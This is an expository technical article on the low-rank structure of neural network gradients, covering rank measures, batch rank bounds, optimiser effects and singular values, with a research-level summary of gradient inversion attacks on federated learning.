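# Low-rank structure of gradients in neural network training: from single examples to batches

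## Gradients, singular values and four ways to measure rank

At each step of training, an algorithm computes how a neural network's error would change with every weight. For one layer, the result is a matrix of the same shape as the layer's weights, called the gradient. The rank of that matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts. A low-rank gradient takes less memory to store and less data to send between computers, because an m × n matrix of rank r needs only r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer at rank 128, that is one sixteenth of the full size. Some training methods use this saving. GaLore, for example, projects each gradient into a small subspace, computes the weight update there and projects the result back. *Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compares GaLore and four other low-rank methods with ordinary training.

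A single input vector gives a weight matrix a gradient of rank one or zero. Training averages the gradients from many inputs, and the average can have any rank up to full rank. Whether these averages are close to low rank in practice depends a good deal on what "rank" and "close" mean.

### A layer and its gradient

At its core, a layer multiplies its input, a vector h of n numbers, by a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, which produces m outputs. A fixed function then acts on those outputs, for instance by setting every negative number to zero, and the result becomes the input to the next layer. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have more parts, but *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (Davis and Drusvyatskiy, 2025) writes out a transformer block and shows that each of its weight matrices also multiplies incoming vectors.

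The loss is a single number that measures how bad the network's output is. In a language model, it is high when the model gave the actual next word a low probability. The weight gradient G is the m × n matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight in the same position in W. Gradient descent subtracts ηG from W, where the learning rate η is a small number.

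Backpropagation computes these derivatives for all layers in one sweep. The network first runs forwards, from input to loss, and stores each layer's input. The algorithm then works backwards from the loss, using the chain rule to pass derivatives from each layer to the one before it. At each layer this gives an error vector δ, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's m outputs. For a single layer input h, G is the outer product δhᵀ.

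Running through the whole training set before every step would take too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a minibatch of B examples at random and averages their gradients. This average is an estimate of the gradient over all the data, and it contains some sampling noise. In text, every token position supplies its own layer input, so a minibatch of 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens supplies N = 32,768 layer inputs.

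### Singular values and energy

Any matrix splits into a sum of outer products, its singular value decomposition:

G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The vectors u₁, u₂, … have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of v₁, v₂, …. Multiplying G by vᵢ gives uᵢ scaled by σᵢ. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 therefore measure how strongly G acts along each direction vᵢ, in order from strongest to weakest.

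The energy of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values, which equals the sum of its squared entries, or the squared Frobenius norm. A singular direction's energy fraction is σᵢ² divided by that total. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, note that a small gradient step lowers the loss by about the learning rate η times the squared length of the gradient. If a step in one layer uses only the r leading singular directions, the same calculation gives η times the energy in those directions. A direction's energy fraction is therefore its share of the predicted decrease in loss from a very small step in that layer. Real steps are larger, so its share of what the network learns may be quite different.

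Energy also determines how well a low-rank matrix can approximate G. The best rank-r approximation keeps the first r terms of the decomposition, and its squared error is the energy of the remaining terms. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) traces this theorem to Schmidt in 1907 and to Eckart and Young in 1936.

### Four measures

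**Exact rank** is the number of nonzero singular values. This is the textbook definition, but it is a poor guide to measured data because a tiny perturbation can change a matrix's rank, as Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) point out in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*. Rounding error alone can turn a rank-one gradient into a full-rank one. Software therefore ignores singular values below some cut-off, so the computed rank depends on the cut-off.

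**Stable rank** is the total energy divided by the largest squared singular value, (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁². It is at least one and at most the exact rank. The textbook *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) recommends it for numerical work because it varies continuously with the matrix.

**Nuclear rank** is the square of the sum of the singular values, divided by the energy: (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)²/(σ₁² + σ₂² + …). Davis and Drusvyatskiy use it to predict when an optimiser benefits from evening out a gradient's singular values. Because the numerator adds the singular values before squaring, many small ones can greatly raise the nuclear rank while contributing little energy.

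**The 90% count** is the smallest number of directions that together hold at least 90% of the energy. It is also the smallest r for which a rank-r approximation can have a squared error of at most 10%. The threshold is a convention, and other papers use 95% or 99%.

If a matrix has r equal singular values and the rest are zero, its exact, stable and nuclear ranks are all r. When the nonzero singular values differ, so do the three ranks, always in the order stable ≤ nuclear ≤ exact. For example, a 100 × 100 matrix whose singular values are one 10 and ninety-nine 1s has energy 100 + 99 = 199. Its stable rank is 199/100 = 1.99, its nuclear rank is 109²/199, or about 60, and its exact rank is 100. Ninety per cent of the energy is 179.1. The top direction supplies 100 and each other direction supplies 1, so reaching 179.1 takes 80 more directions, and the 90% count is 81.

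Two other matrices help show what affects these numbers. In the first, which Ipsen and Saibaba use as an illustration, each singular value is half the previous one. The second is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with one large singular value and many very small ones.

| Singular values | Exact rank | Stable rank | Nuclear rank | Directions for 90% of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, then ninety-nine 1s | 100 | 1.99 | 59.7 | 81 |
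| 1, 1/2, 1/4, … (100 values) | 100 | 1.33 | 3.0 | 2 |
| 10, then 999 values of 0.1 | 1,000 | 1.10 | 110 | 1 |

All three matrices have a stable rank below two. Two directions approximate the halving matrix well, capturing 94% of its energy, but the best rank-two approximation of the matrix with ninety-nine 1s captures only 51%.

A stable rank of s means only that the top direction holds 1/s of the energy, so a rank-s approximation may be inaccurate. Because no direction holds more than the top one, capturing 90% of the energy takes at least 0.9s directions, but the stable rank sets no useful upper limit on the number needed. In the 100 × 100 example, the lower limit is 1.8 and the true count is 81. Shivagunde and colleagues correctly describe a matrix of stable rank 1 as essentially rank one, and at a stable rank of 1.1 the top direction still holds 91% of the energy. At 2 it holds half,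 and at 5 a fifth, with the remainder spread over few directions or many.

Unlike the exact rank, the stable rank is also sensitive to the size of the largest singular value. Ipsen and Saibaba study a family of diagonal matrices that includes the 100 × 100 example. In that example, deleting the column that contains the 10 leaves ninety-nine equal singular values and raises the stable rank from 1.99 to 99, although deleting a column can never raise the exact rank. A low stable rank may therefore reflect one large component on top of a tail that is not low rank.

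The nuclear rank can mislead in the opposite way. In the last row of the table it is 110, although one direction carries 91% of the energy. A high nuclear rank shows that the singular values have a long tail, but a low-rank approximation may still lose little energy.

The term "effective rank" is used for at least two quantities. Ipsen and Saibaba note that some authors use it for the stable rank. Shivagunde and colleagues instead divide the singular values by their sum, treat the results as probabilities and take the exponential of the entropy. For the 100 × 100 example, the stable rank is 1.99 and the entropy-based measure is about 88. Shivagunde and colleagues also report a threshold rank, the number of singular values above 0.1. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant can change the threshold rank but not the other measures.

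### Two claims about low-rank gradients

In deep learning, Balzano and colleagues distinguish between low-rank weights, low-rank adapters (small trainable matrices added to a finished model), low-rank gradients and low-rank activations. The term "low-rank gradient" itself covers two different claims.

The single-matrix claim is that a few singular values of G hold most of its energy for one layer at one training step. The following sections are about this claim. The shared-subspace claim is that if we flatten the gradients of all layers into one long vector at each of many training steps, these vectors all lie close to one low-dimensional space.

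Low rank in each gradient matrix does not imply that the gradients from different steps span a low-dimensional subspace, nor does the reverse hold. Consider a layer with 100 × 100 weights whose gradient at every step is a non-zero multiple of the identity matrix. Flattened into vectors, these gradients all lie on a single line, yet each matrix has rank 100 and equal singular values. If the gradient instead has one non-zero entry, in a new position at each step, then every gradient has rank one, but after 10,000 steps they span all 10,000 dimensions.

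Gur-Ari and colleagues provided the best-known evidence for a shared subspace. They trained image classifiers and compared the gradient with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. With ten classes, the ten directions of strongest curvature soon contained almost the whole gradient, and the space they span changed little over long stretches of training. In *Recycling Model Updates in Federated Learning* (2022), Azam, Hosseinalipour and colleagues collected the gradients from successive passes through the data and counted the principal components needed to explain 95% and 99% of their variance. The count was often only a tenth of the number of gradients collected. However, that number already limits the rank, since a hundred gradients can span at most a hundred dimensions however many weights the network has. *Gradient Descent for Low-Rank Functions*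 (2022) formalizes the claim as a property of the loss function, whose gradient at any setting of the weights lies in one fixed subspace or inside a cone around it.

Later work has made the shared subspace look less important for learning. In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) waited until the gradient lay almost wholly in the high-curvature subspace, then restricted each SGD step to that subspace, and the loss stopped falling. When they instead removed that part of each step and kept only the small remainder, training went on as well as before. A loss with two weights, ½(1000x² + y²), illustrates their explanation. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5 the gradient is (10, 0.5), so x holds more than 99% of its energy, while y accounts for most of the remaining loss. SGD's noise keeps moving x away from zero and the gradient keeps moving it back, so the large component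 does little to reduce the loss over time. With full-batch gradient descent, which has no such noise, the alignment disappeared. These experiments used small networks and at most 5,000 training examples, and they concern directions of curvature rather than the singular directions of one layer. They still give reason not to treat a direction's share of the gradient's energy as a measure of its usefulness for learning.

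The subspace may also change during training. In *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) took gradients from many minibatches at a single checkpoint of a small transformer and found them concentrated in few dimensions. However, the useful directions drifted substantially within 100 steps. In models with billions of parameters, they could only partly confirm this concentration, because sampling noise distorts simple estimates of rank.

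Over a whole training run, too, weights can follow a path of few dimensions even when the changes to individual matrices are far from low rank. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97. Between two and six directions in the space of all weights were enough to rebuild a final model that kept over 95% of its accuracy. Yet the total change in a typical weight matrix needed about half of that matrix's directions to capture 90% of the change's energy. These changes accumulated over thousands of steps, so they do not give the rank of any one gradient.

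The weights can follow a simple path even when the gradients are not simple. In *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, Xu (2026) found that one direction accounted for 60–80% of the weights' long-run movement in a 51-million-parameter language model. Gradients from single batches aligned with this direction about as weakly as random vectors would. The direction emerged only after AdamW, an optimiser that averages past gradients and rescales each weight's step, had combined many gradients.

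The two claims are easy to confuse. *Subspace Networks* (2025), a paper on decentralised training, assumes that weight gradients stay within a low-dimensional subspace, citing measured stable ranks of layer gradients and earlier findings about the Hessian. The Hessian findings concern whole-network vectors over time. The stable ranks concern single matrices, but a gradient can have a low stable rank and still have full rank, as in the 100 × 100 example.

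## Why one input vector gives a rank-one gradient, and what exact algebra says about batches

The derivative of the loss with respect to each weight is the product of a number that depends only on the weight's row and a number that depends only on its column, so the matrix of these derivatives has rank one.

### The derivation for one layer input

Let z = Wh be the layer's output. Its j-th entry is

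z_j = W_j1 h_1 + W_j2 h_2 + … + W_jn h_n.

The weight W_jk appears only in z_j, where it multiplies h_k. Raising W_jk by a small amount ε therefore raises z_j by εh_k and leaves the other outputs alone. Since δ_j is the derivative of the loss with respect to z_j, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂W_jk = (∂L/∂z_j)(∂z_j/∂W_jk) = δ_j h_k.

These are the entries of the outer product δhᵀ. Row j is the layer input h scaled by δ_j, so all rows are parallel and G has rank one, or rank zero if δ or h is zero. This holds for any depth, any differentiable loss, and whatever the rest of the network does with z, provided that W multiplies only one vector. If the layer has a bias vector, its gradient is δ by the same argument.

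For example, let W have rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and let h = (1, 2, 2). The output is z = (3, 4). If the target is (0, 0) and the loss is half the squared distance to it, then δ = (3, 4), and G has rows (3, 6, 6) and (4, 8, 8). The vector h has length 3 and δ has length 5. Taking out these lengths gives the singular value decomposition directly:

G = 15 · (3/5, 4/5)(1/3, 2/3, 2/3)ᵀ.

The only nonzero singular value of G is ‖δ‖‖h‖ = 15. The squared entries of G sum to 225 = 15², so this one direction accounts for the entire sum.

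A gradient descent step changes W by −ηδhᵀ, which changes the output for the same h by −η‖h‖²δ. With η = 0.1, the output moves from (3, 4) to (0.3, 0.4), a distance of 4.5. This equals the weight change's singular value, 1.5, times the length of h, 3. A matrix can multiply a vector's length by at most its largest singular value, so no weight change with the same largest singular value could move this output further. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, show that every gradient descent step on a single example reaches this limit. In a layer with n inputs, a random weight change with the same energy would typically move the output √n times less, which is 64 times less when n = 4,096.

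The result applies only to the input that produced the gradient. For another layer input h′, the same step changes the output by −η(h·h′)δ, which is zero if h′ is perpendicular to h.

### When one example gives many outer products

The chain rule makes the gradient of a weight matrix a sum of outer products, one for each vector the matrix multiplies. In many networks, a matrix multiplies many vectors for a single training example.

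In a transformer, each weight matrix acts on every token position. *DAGER* (2024), a paper on recovering private text from gradients, therefore bounds the gradient's rank by the number of non-padding tokens in the batch rather than the number of sequences. Attention lets one position influence the loss at others, which changes the entries of the error vectors, but each position still contributes one outer product.

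A convolutional layer slides a small filter over an image. *Low-Rank Training of Deep Neural Networks for Emerging Memory Technology* (Gural, Nadeau et al., 2020) writes the filter as a matrix that multiplies one flattened image patch for each output pixel. A 3 × 3 filter with 64 input and 64 output channels becomes a 64 × 576 matrix. If the output is 32 × 32 pixels, the gradient from one image is a sum of 1,024 outer products, more than the 64 needed for full rank.

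A recurrent network applies the same matrices at each time step. Kiani, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) prove in *projUNN* that the gradient of the matrix linking one hidden state to the next has rank at most the batch size times the sequence length. Baker, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Low-Rank Learning by Design* that even one sequence of T steps can therefore give a gradient of rank T.

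The count can also depend on how the programmer represents the layer. Kiani and colleagues use filters as wide as the image and store them by spatial frequency. Convolution then becomes a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency, with one input vector per image. With 512 channels and a batch of 128 images, each 512 × 512 gradient has rank at most 128.

For an embedding layer, which looks up a vector for each token, the gradient's rank is at most the number of distinct tokens in the batch. Looking up a token is the same as multiplying the embedding matrix by a vector with a 1 in that token's position and zeros elsewhere. If a token occurs a thousand times, all thousand outer products share this vector and add up to a single outer product. Some language models reuse the embedding matrix as their output layer, which adds further outer products for the positions where the model makes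 predictions.

| Layer | Maximum number of independent outer products from one example |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, one vector per example | 1 |
| Transformer weight matrix | Number of token positions |
| Convolution, as a matrix acting on patches | Number of output pixels |
| Recurrent weight matrix | Number of time steps |
| Embedding (not reused as the output layer) | Number of distinct tokens |

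Batch normalisation makes the loss on one example depend on all the others in the batch, because it rescales each output of a layer using that output's mean and standard deviation over the batch. In a batch of N examples, the gradient of one example's loss is then a sum of up to N outer products. The gradient of the whole batch's loss still has one outer product per layer input, but its rank is at most N − 1. This is because adding the same constant to one output for every example has no effect after normalisation, so the error vectors sum to zero. Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, rescales each vector separately, so it does not couple examples.

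### The batch formula and its rank bound

When the loss is an average over N layer inputs, the gradient is

G = (1/N)(δ₁h₁ᵀ + δ₂h₂ᵀ + … + δ_N h_Nᵀ),

where δᵢ is the derivative of the summed loss with respect to the i-th output. If the error vectors are the columns of an m × N matrix Δ, and the layer inputs are the columns of an n × N matrix H, the formula becomes G = ΔHᵀ/N. The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of either factor, so

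rank(G) ≤ min(rank(Δ), rank(H)) ≤ min(N, m, n).

In the numerical example, suppose a second example has layer input (2, 1, −2) and error vector (4, −3). The average gradient then has rows (5.5, 5, −1) and (−1, 2.5, 7). These rows are not parallel, so the rank is two. If the second example instead has the same layer input as the first, (1, 2, 2), and keeps the error vector (4, −3), the average has rows (3.5, 7, 7) and (0.5, 1, 1), and the rank stays at one. An additional example raises the rank only if it adds both a new input direction and a new error direction.

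If N is at most min(m, n) and Δ and H both have rank N, then G has rank exactly N. With more layer inputs, Δ and H can both have full rank while G does not. For example, in linear regression, the errors at the best fit are uncorrelated with the inputs over the whole dataset, so G is zero even if Δ and H have full rank.

The bound is useful only for small batches. In a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, one sequence of 4,096 tokens can give a full-rank gradient. The minibatch of 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens from the previous section supplies 32,768 outer products, eight times the layer's width, and pretraining batches for large language models often contain millions of tokens. At these sizes, the batch formula by itself does not guarantee a reduced rank.

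Saving memory requires an even smaller batch. Storing Δ and H takes N(m + n) numbers. For this layer, that is fewer than the full gradient contains only if N is below 2,048. Gural and colleagues, who work on small devices with little memory, avoid this limit by reducing the sum to a fixed rank r after adding each outer product. They never store more than r + 1 columns per factor, but the result is an approximation.

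Yang and colleagues extend their single-example analysis to batches by assuming that the batch size stays fixed as the network gets wider. The rank bound is strong in this case, but it cannot explain the low stable rank they also measured in batches much larger than the layer width.

### Recovering inputs from small-batch gradients

Attacks on federated learning, where participants keep their data private and send only gradients to a central server, confirm the small-batch result in practice. When N is below both layer dimensions and the two factors have rank N, the rows of G span the same space as the layer inputs, so anyone who sees the gradient knows that space. Without added noise, they can usually tell the batch size too, because it equals the rank of G. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) notes this for fully connected layers.

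For a single example, dividing any row of the weight gradient by the matching nonzero entry of the bias gradient gives the input. For a batch, the same division gives a weighted average of the inputs, with weights that add up to one but may be negative. An attacker can't recover the individual inputs just by factoring the batch's weight gradient, because many pairs of matrices have the same product.

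*SPEAR* (2024), an attack by Dimitrov and colleagues, separates them using the zeros that ReLU produces. ReLU, the activation function that sets negative numbers to zero, makes about half the entries of Δ zero at the start of training. The algorithm factors G into two thin matrices and picks B − 1 rows of the left-hand matrix at random. If one example has zero error in all of those rows, they determine that example's error vector up to scale. The algorithm identifies a correct solution by its many zeros. It recovered batches of up to about 25 ImageNet images exactly. The search time grows exponentially with the batch size, and at B = 25 only about one random choice in 670,000 has the required zeros.

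*SPEAR++* (2025) replaces the random search with an optimisation method. In a network 4,000 units wide, it recovered all 100 test batches of 150 small images, but only 7% of batches of 210. At width 1,000, it recovered every batch of 65 images but no batch of 150. The attack therefore fails at batch sizes well below the layer width. The gradient is still rank-deficient at those sizes, so separating the inputs is harder than finding the space they span.

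Text is easier to recover because the vocabulary is finite. *DAGER* computes the layer input that each possible token would produce at each position and checks whether it lies in the space that the gradient spans. A random vector has probability zero of lying in a lower-dimensional space, so the check rejects almost all wrong tokens. Repeating the check with the next layer's gradient shows how the tokens combine into sequences. The attack recovered batches of up to 128 sequences almost perfectly on models including GPT-2 and Llama 2. It works only if the total number of tokens in the batch is smaller than the layer's width, because a full-rank gradient spans the whole space and every token would pass the check.

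### Bounds from the architecture

The design of a network can limit the rank even when the batch is large. The simplest limit is the shape of the matrix, because a layer with 16 outputs cannot have a gradient of rank above 16. In a linear network, which has no activation functions, the same limit also applies to the gradients of the other layers.

In a linear network with L layers, the inputs to layer i are the network's inputs X multiplied by all earlier weight matrices, and its error vectors are the output errors Δ_L multiplied by the transposes of all later ones. Each multiplication can lower the rank but cannot raise it, so the rank of the gradient is at most the smallest of rank(X), rank(Δ_L) and the ranks of all the other layers' weight matrices. Baker and colleagues mistakenly include layer i's own weight matrix in this minimum. Their formula would make the gradient zero for a one-layer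 network whose weights are all zero, but that gradient is generally nonzero.

This bound has three main consequences for linear networks:

- **Bottlenecks.** A narrow layer limits the gradient rank throughout the network. Baker and colleagues trained a three-layer network of width 128 to reproduce its inputs. When they narrowed the middle layer to 16 units, the gradients in all layers stayed within the predicted limit of 16.
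- **Few outputs.** A classifier with ten classes has gradients of rank at most ten in every layer. With the usual softmax and cross-entropy loss the limit is nine, because the ten output errors of each example sum to zero.
- **Low-dimensional data.** If the inputs lie in a k-dimensional space, no layer's gradient has rank above k.

This argument fails when the network has activation functions. Suppose a single output sends back the parallel error vectors (1, 1) and (2, 2) for two examples. If ReLU switches off the second unit for one example and the first unit for the other, the vectors become (1, 0) and (0, 2), which are linearly independent. A ReLU classifier with ten outputs can therefore have hidden-layer gradients of rank far above ten.

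Baker and colleagues tested how much of the gradient's rank activation functions restore in a fully connected network of width 128 with a two-unit bottleneck. They used leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a chosen slope instead of setting them to zero. With a slope of zero, which is ordinary ReLU, the gradients recovered only part of their rank. Positive slopes restored more, but the rank fell back towards two as the slope approached one and the function became nearly linear. The reported ranks count singular values above a cut-off near the limit of numerical precision, so they do not measure how much energy the restored directions hold.

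Sharing weights over time can also restore rank. In a linear recurrent network, a two-unit bottleneck supplies error vectors from the same two-dimensional space at every time step. The recurrent weights carry each step's errors back to the previous step and map them to new directions. Each step can therefore add two dimensions, so 50 steps allow a rank of up to 100. When Baker and colleagues ran backpropagation over longer stretches of a sequence, the gradients next to the bottleneck did gain rank. Sharing weights without recurrence would not have this effect, because in a linear network that processes each position separately, the errors at all positions stay in the same two-dimensional space.

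These limits mostly don't apply to transformers. Transformers contain nonlinear functions, and their skip connections add a layer's input to its output, so signals can bypass a narrow layer. A language model also has one output per vocabulary entry, and its vocabulary is usually much larger than its width. One exception is the first attention layer of a model that does not add position information to its embeddings. Every occurrence of a token gives that layer the same input, so the gradients of its query, key and value matrices have rank at most the number of distinct tokens in the batch.

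### What optimisers do to exact rank

Plain SGD multiplies the gradient G by the learning rate, so the weight update has the same rank as G. Most other optimisers do not preserve the rank.

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average of past ones. Pethick, Antonakopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale*, write it as

dₖ = (1 − α)dₖ₋₁ + αgₖ,

where gₖ is the gradient at step k and α is between zero and one. The average contains every earlier gradient, with weights that shrink over time. Even if each gradient has rank one, the average can have rank k after k steps, until it reaches full rank. At the common setting α = 0.1, a gradient from 22 steps ago still has about a tenth of the weight of the newest one. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, adds a multiple of W to the update, and W usually has full rank.

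In theory, the optimiser Muon should preserve exact rank, because it makes the nonzero singular values of its update roughly equal and leaves the zero ones at zero. But Pethick and colleagues note that Newton–Schulz, the fast iteration Muon uses, may turn a low-rank input into a full-rank output. The likely cause is rounding error, which creates tiny singular values that the iteration then enlarges.

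Other optimisers change each entry of the gradient separately. SignSGD keeps only the sign of each entry. For a single outer product, the sign of δ_j h_k is the sign of δ_j times the sign of h_k, so the result is again an outer product and still has rank one. This does not extend to sums. Consider the 3 × 3 matrix whose entry in row j and column k is j − k + ½. It is a sum of two outer products and has rank two:

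| Row | Entries | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | +, −, − |
| 2 | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 | +, +, − |
| 3 | 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 | +, +, + |

Replacing each sign with +1 or −1 gives a matrix of rank three. The same rule works at any size, so a batch of two examples can have a 4,096 × 4,096 gradient of rank two whose sign matrix has rank 4,096.

Adam and its variant AdamW divide each entry of the momentum by the square root of a running average of that entry's squared gradients. If the momentum and this average both start from the first gradient, the first step is almost exactly a sign update, so a rank-one gradient gives a nearly rank-one step. Later steps combine several gradients before the division, and the result generally has full rank.

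The 4,096 × 4,096 sign matrix has full rank, but its stable rank is only about 2.5, and four directions account for 90% of its energy.

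## How similar inputs and errors shape the singular values of a batch gradient

A large batch can have a full-rank gradient, but the size of each singular value depends on how much the outer products in the batch overlap. If many layer inputs point in similar directions and their error vectors do too, the outer products reinforce each other and produce one large singular value. If similar inputs come with opposite errors, the outer products cancel.

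### Inner products determine the singular values

The batch formula is G = ΔHᵀ/N, where the columns of Δ are the error vectors and the columns of H are the layer inputs. The squared singular values of G are the eigenvalues of

GGᵀ = (1/N²) Δ HᵀH Δᵀ.

When two matrices X and Y can be multiplied in either order, XY and YX have the same non-zero eigenvalues. Moving Δᵀ from the end of the product to the front therefore leaves the non-zero eigenvalues unchanged, and the non-zero squared singular values of G are the non-zero eigenvalues of

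(1/N²) K_δ K_h, where K_δ = ΔᵀΔ and K_h = HᵀH.

K_h and K_δ are N × N matrices whose entries in row i and column j are the inner products hᵢ·hⱼ and δᵢ·δⱼ, respectively. An inner product depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, so rotating all the layer inputs together changes the singular directions of G but not its singular values.

The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which gives the energy of the gradient:

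energy of G = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (δᵢ·δⱼ)(hᵢ·hⱼ).

Two examples raise the energy of the batch gradient if their inputs and their errors are both similar or both opposed. They lower it if one pair is similar and the other opposed, and leave it unchanged if the two inputs or the two errors are perpendicular.

This formula is useful in differentially private training, which limits each example's influence and so needs the length of each example's gradient. *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (Bu, Mao and Xu, 2022) computes that length from the two inner-product matrices without building the gradient. For an example with T positions, this saves memory when 2T² is less than the number of weights in the layer. With the 32,768 layer inputs of the earlier minibatch, each inner-product matrix would have over a billion entries, while a 4,096 ×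 4,096 gradient has 17 million. For large batches, the identity is therefore mainly useful for reasoning about the singular values.

### From two examples to a large batch

Take two examples whose inputs and errors all have length one. Let a be the cosine of the angle between the inputs and b the cosine of the angle between the errors. Then K_h has ones on its diagonal and a elsewhere, and K_δ has ones on its diagonal and b elsewhere. Both matrices have the eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their eigenvalues multiply, and the squared singular values of G are

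(1 + a)(1 + b)/4 and (1 − a)(1 − b)/4.

| Input cosine a | Error cosine b | Squared singular values | Energy | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.475, 0.025 | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9025, 0.0025 | 0.905 | 1.003 |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.0475, 0.0475 | 0.095 | 2 |

The two-example gradient in the previous section matches the first row except in the lengths of its vectors. Its inputs (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, −2) are perpendicular, and so are its errors (3, 4) and (4, −3), so both singular values are 7.5.

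In the second row, similar inputs make the gradient nearly rank one, even though the errors are perpendicular. The total energy is the same as in the first row, but 95% of it lies in one direction.

In the last row the inputs are just as similar, but the stable rank is back to 2. The two outer products change the layer's response to the shared input direction by nearly opposite amounts, so they mostly cancel along that direction. The remaining gradient has less than a fifth of the energy in the first row and no dominant direction.

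In a large batch, much weaker similarities have the same effect. Suppose that every pair among N unit-length inputs has cosine a, and every pair among the N unit-length errors has cosine b. Up to the factor 1/N², the squared singular values are then

(1 + (N − 1)a)(1 + (N − 1)b), once, and (1 − a)(1 − b), N − 1 times.

With N = 1,000, a = 0.1 and perpendicular errors, the stable rank is 9.9, even though no two inputs are very similar. If each pair of errors instead has a cosine of 0.01, the stable rank falls to 1.8. In both cases, the gradient has one large singular value and 999 smaller ones that are all equal.

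In a large batch, a slightly negative b is also enough for the errors to cancel. If b = −1/(N − 1), about −0.001 here, the first expression is zero and the spike disappears. This is the most negative value that all pairs can share, and it occurs exactly when the error vectors add up to zero. It is hard to distinguish b = −0.001 from b = 0.01 by checking individual pairs of errors, but their average shows the difference clearly.

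### Random inputs, with and without a mean

To judge whether a measured stable rank is low, we can compare it with the value for a batch with no structure. Suppose the entries of the layer inputs and error vectors are all independent with mean zero, the entries of each kind have the same variance, and N is much larger than m and n. Each entry of G is then an average of many independent products, so G behaves like a matrix of independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation s.

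Its energy is about mns². Its largest singular value is about s(√m + √n), a standard result that Yang and colleagues use to set the scale of initial weights. The stable rank is therefore about

mn/(√m + √n)².

For a square matrix, this is a quarter of the width, or 75 at width 300, so even a pure-noise gradient has a stable rank well below its exact rank of 300. The formula is accurate only for large batches. For Gaussian inputs and errors at width 300, random-matrix theory gives a stable rank of about 44 for N = 300 and 69 for N = 3,000.

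Now let the inputs be ReLU outputs of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and keep the errors independent of the inputs, with mean zero. ReLU never gives a negative output, so each entry has a positive mean, 1/√(2π) or about 0.40, and its mean square is 1/2. Two such inputs have a typical cosine of (1/(2π))/(1/2) = 1/π, or about 0.32.

Every input is the sum of a constant vector, whose entries are all 0.40, and a random part with mean zero, so the gradient is also a sum of two parts. The first part is the outer product of the constant vector and the average error vector, and it contains a fraction 1/π (about 32%) of the energy. The second part comes from the random parts of the inputs. It is a matrix like the structureless one and contains the remaining 68%. At width 300, each direction in this second matrix has less than 1% of the total energy, so the constant vector's direction dominates.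 As the width grows, the stable rank tends to π and the nuclear rank to 0.49 times the width.

| 300 × 300 gradient, large N | Stable rank | Nuclear rank | Directions for 90% of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-mean random inputs | 75 | 216 | 153 |
| ReLU outputs | 3.1 | 161 | 134 |

The mean lowers the stable rank by a factor of 24 but hardly changes the number of directions needed for 90% of the energy. So ReLU inputs can explain a very low stable rank without making the gradient easy to compress.

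These calculations assume that errors are independent of inputs. In a real network, each example determines both the layer input and the prediction error, so the two are usually related. With independent, zero-mean errors, the average of δhᵀ over all possible data is zero, so both rows of the table describe only sampling noise. A new batch of ReLU outputs would produce a spike with nearly the same input direction but an output direction unrelated to the first batch's. A low stable rank in one minibatch therefore does not show that its leading direction is useful for learning.

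### When the average error is zero

Any batch gradient splits exactly into a mean part and a centred part. With h̄ the average layer input and δ̄ the average error vector,

G = δ̄h̄ᵀ + (1/N) Σᵢ (δᵢ − δ̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ.

The cross terms vanish because deviations from an average add up to zero. Cao, Huang and colleagues use this split in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) to train language models with four-bit numbers. They convert the means and the deviations to four bits separately, because a large mean widens the range that the four-bit numbers must cover.

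A large average input produces a spike only if the average error δ̄ is also large enough. If the layer has a bias vector, δ̄ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that bias. Once training has brought the bias to its optimum, this gradient is zero over the full dataset, so the mean part of the full-batch weight gradient is also zero, however large the average input is.

For example, in the output layer of a language model trained with cross-entropy loss, the error for each vocabulary token is its predicted probability, minus one if that token comes next. The average error is therefore the token's average predicted probability minus its frequency. An optimal bias makes the two equal over the whole dataset. In a single minibatch, some tokens will still occur slightly more or less often than predicted, so their average errors will not be exactly zero.

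Suppose the full-batch average error is zero and the N errors in a minibatch are independent. The minibatch average is then about √N times shorter than a typical error vector, or 181 times shorter when N = 32,768. This average can still produce the largest singular value, because the noise in the centred part shrinks at the same rate. Any learning signal in the centred part does not shrink, so the singular value produced by the average should be less prominent in larger batches. Its prominence may fall more slowly with batch size for text, where errors at neighbouring positions are often related.

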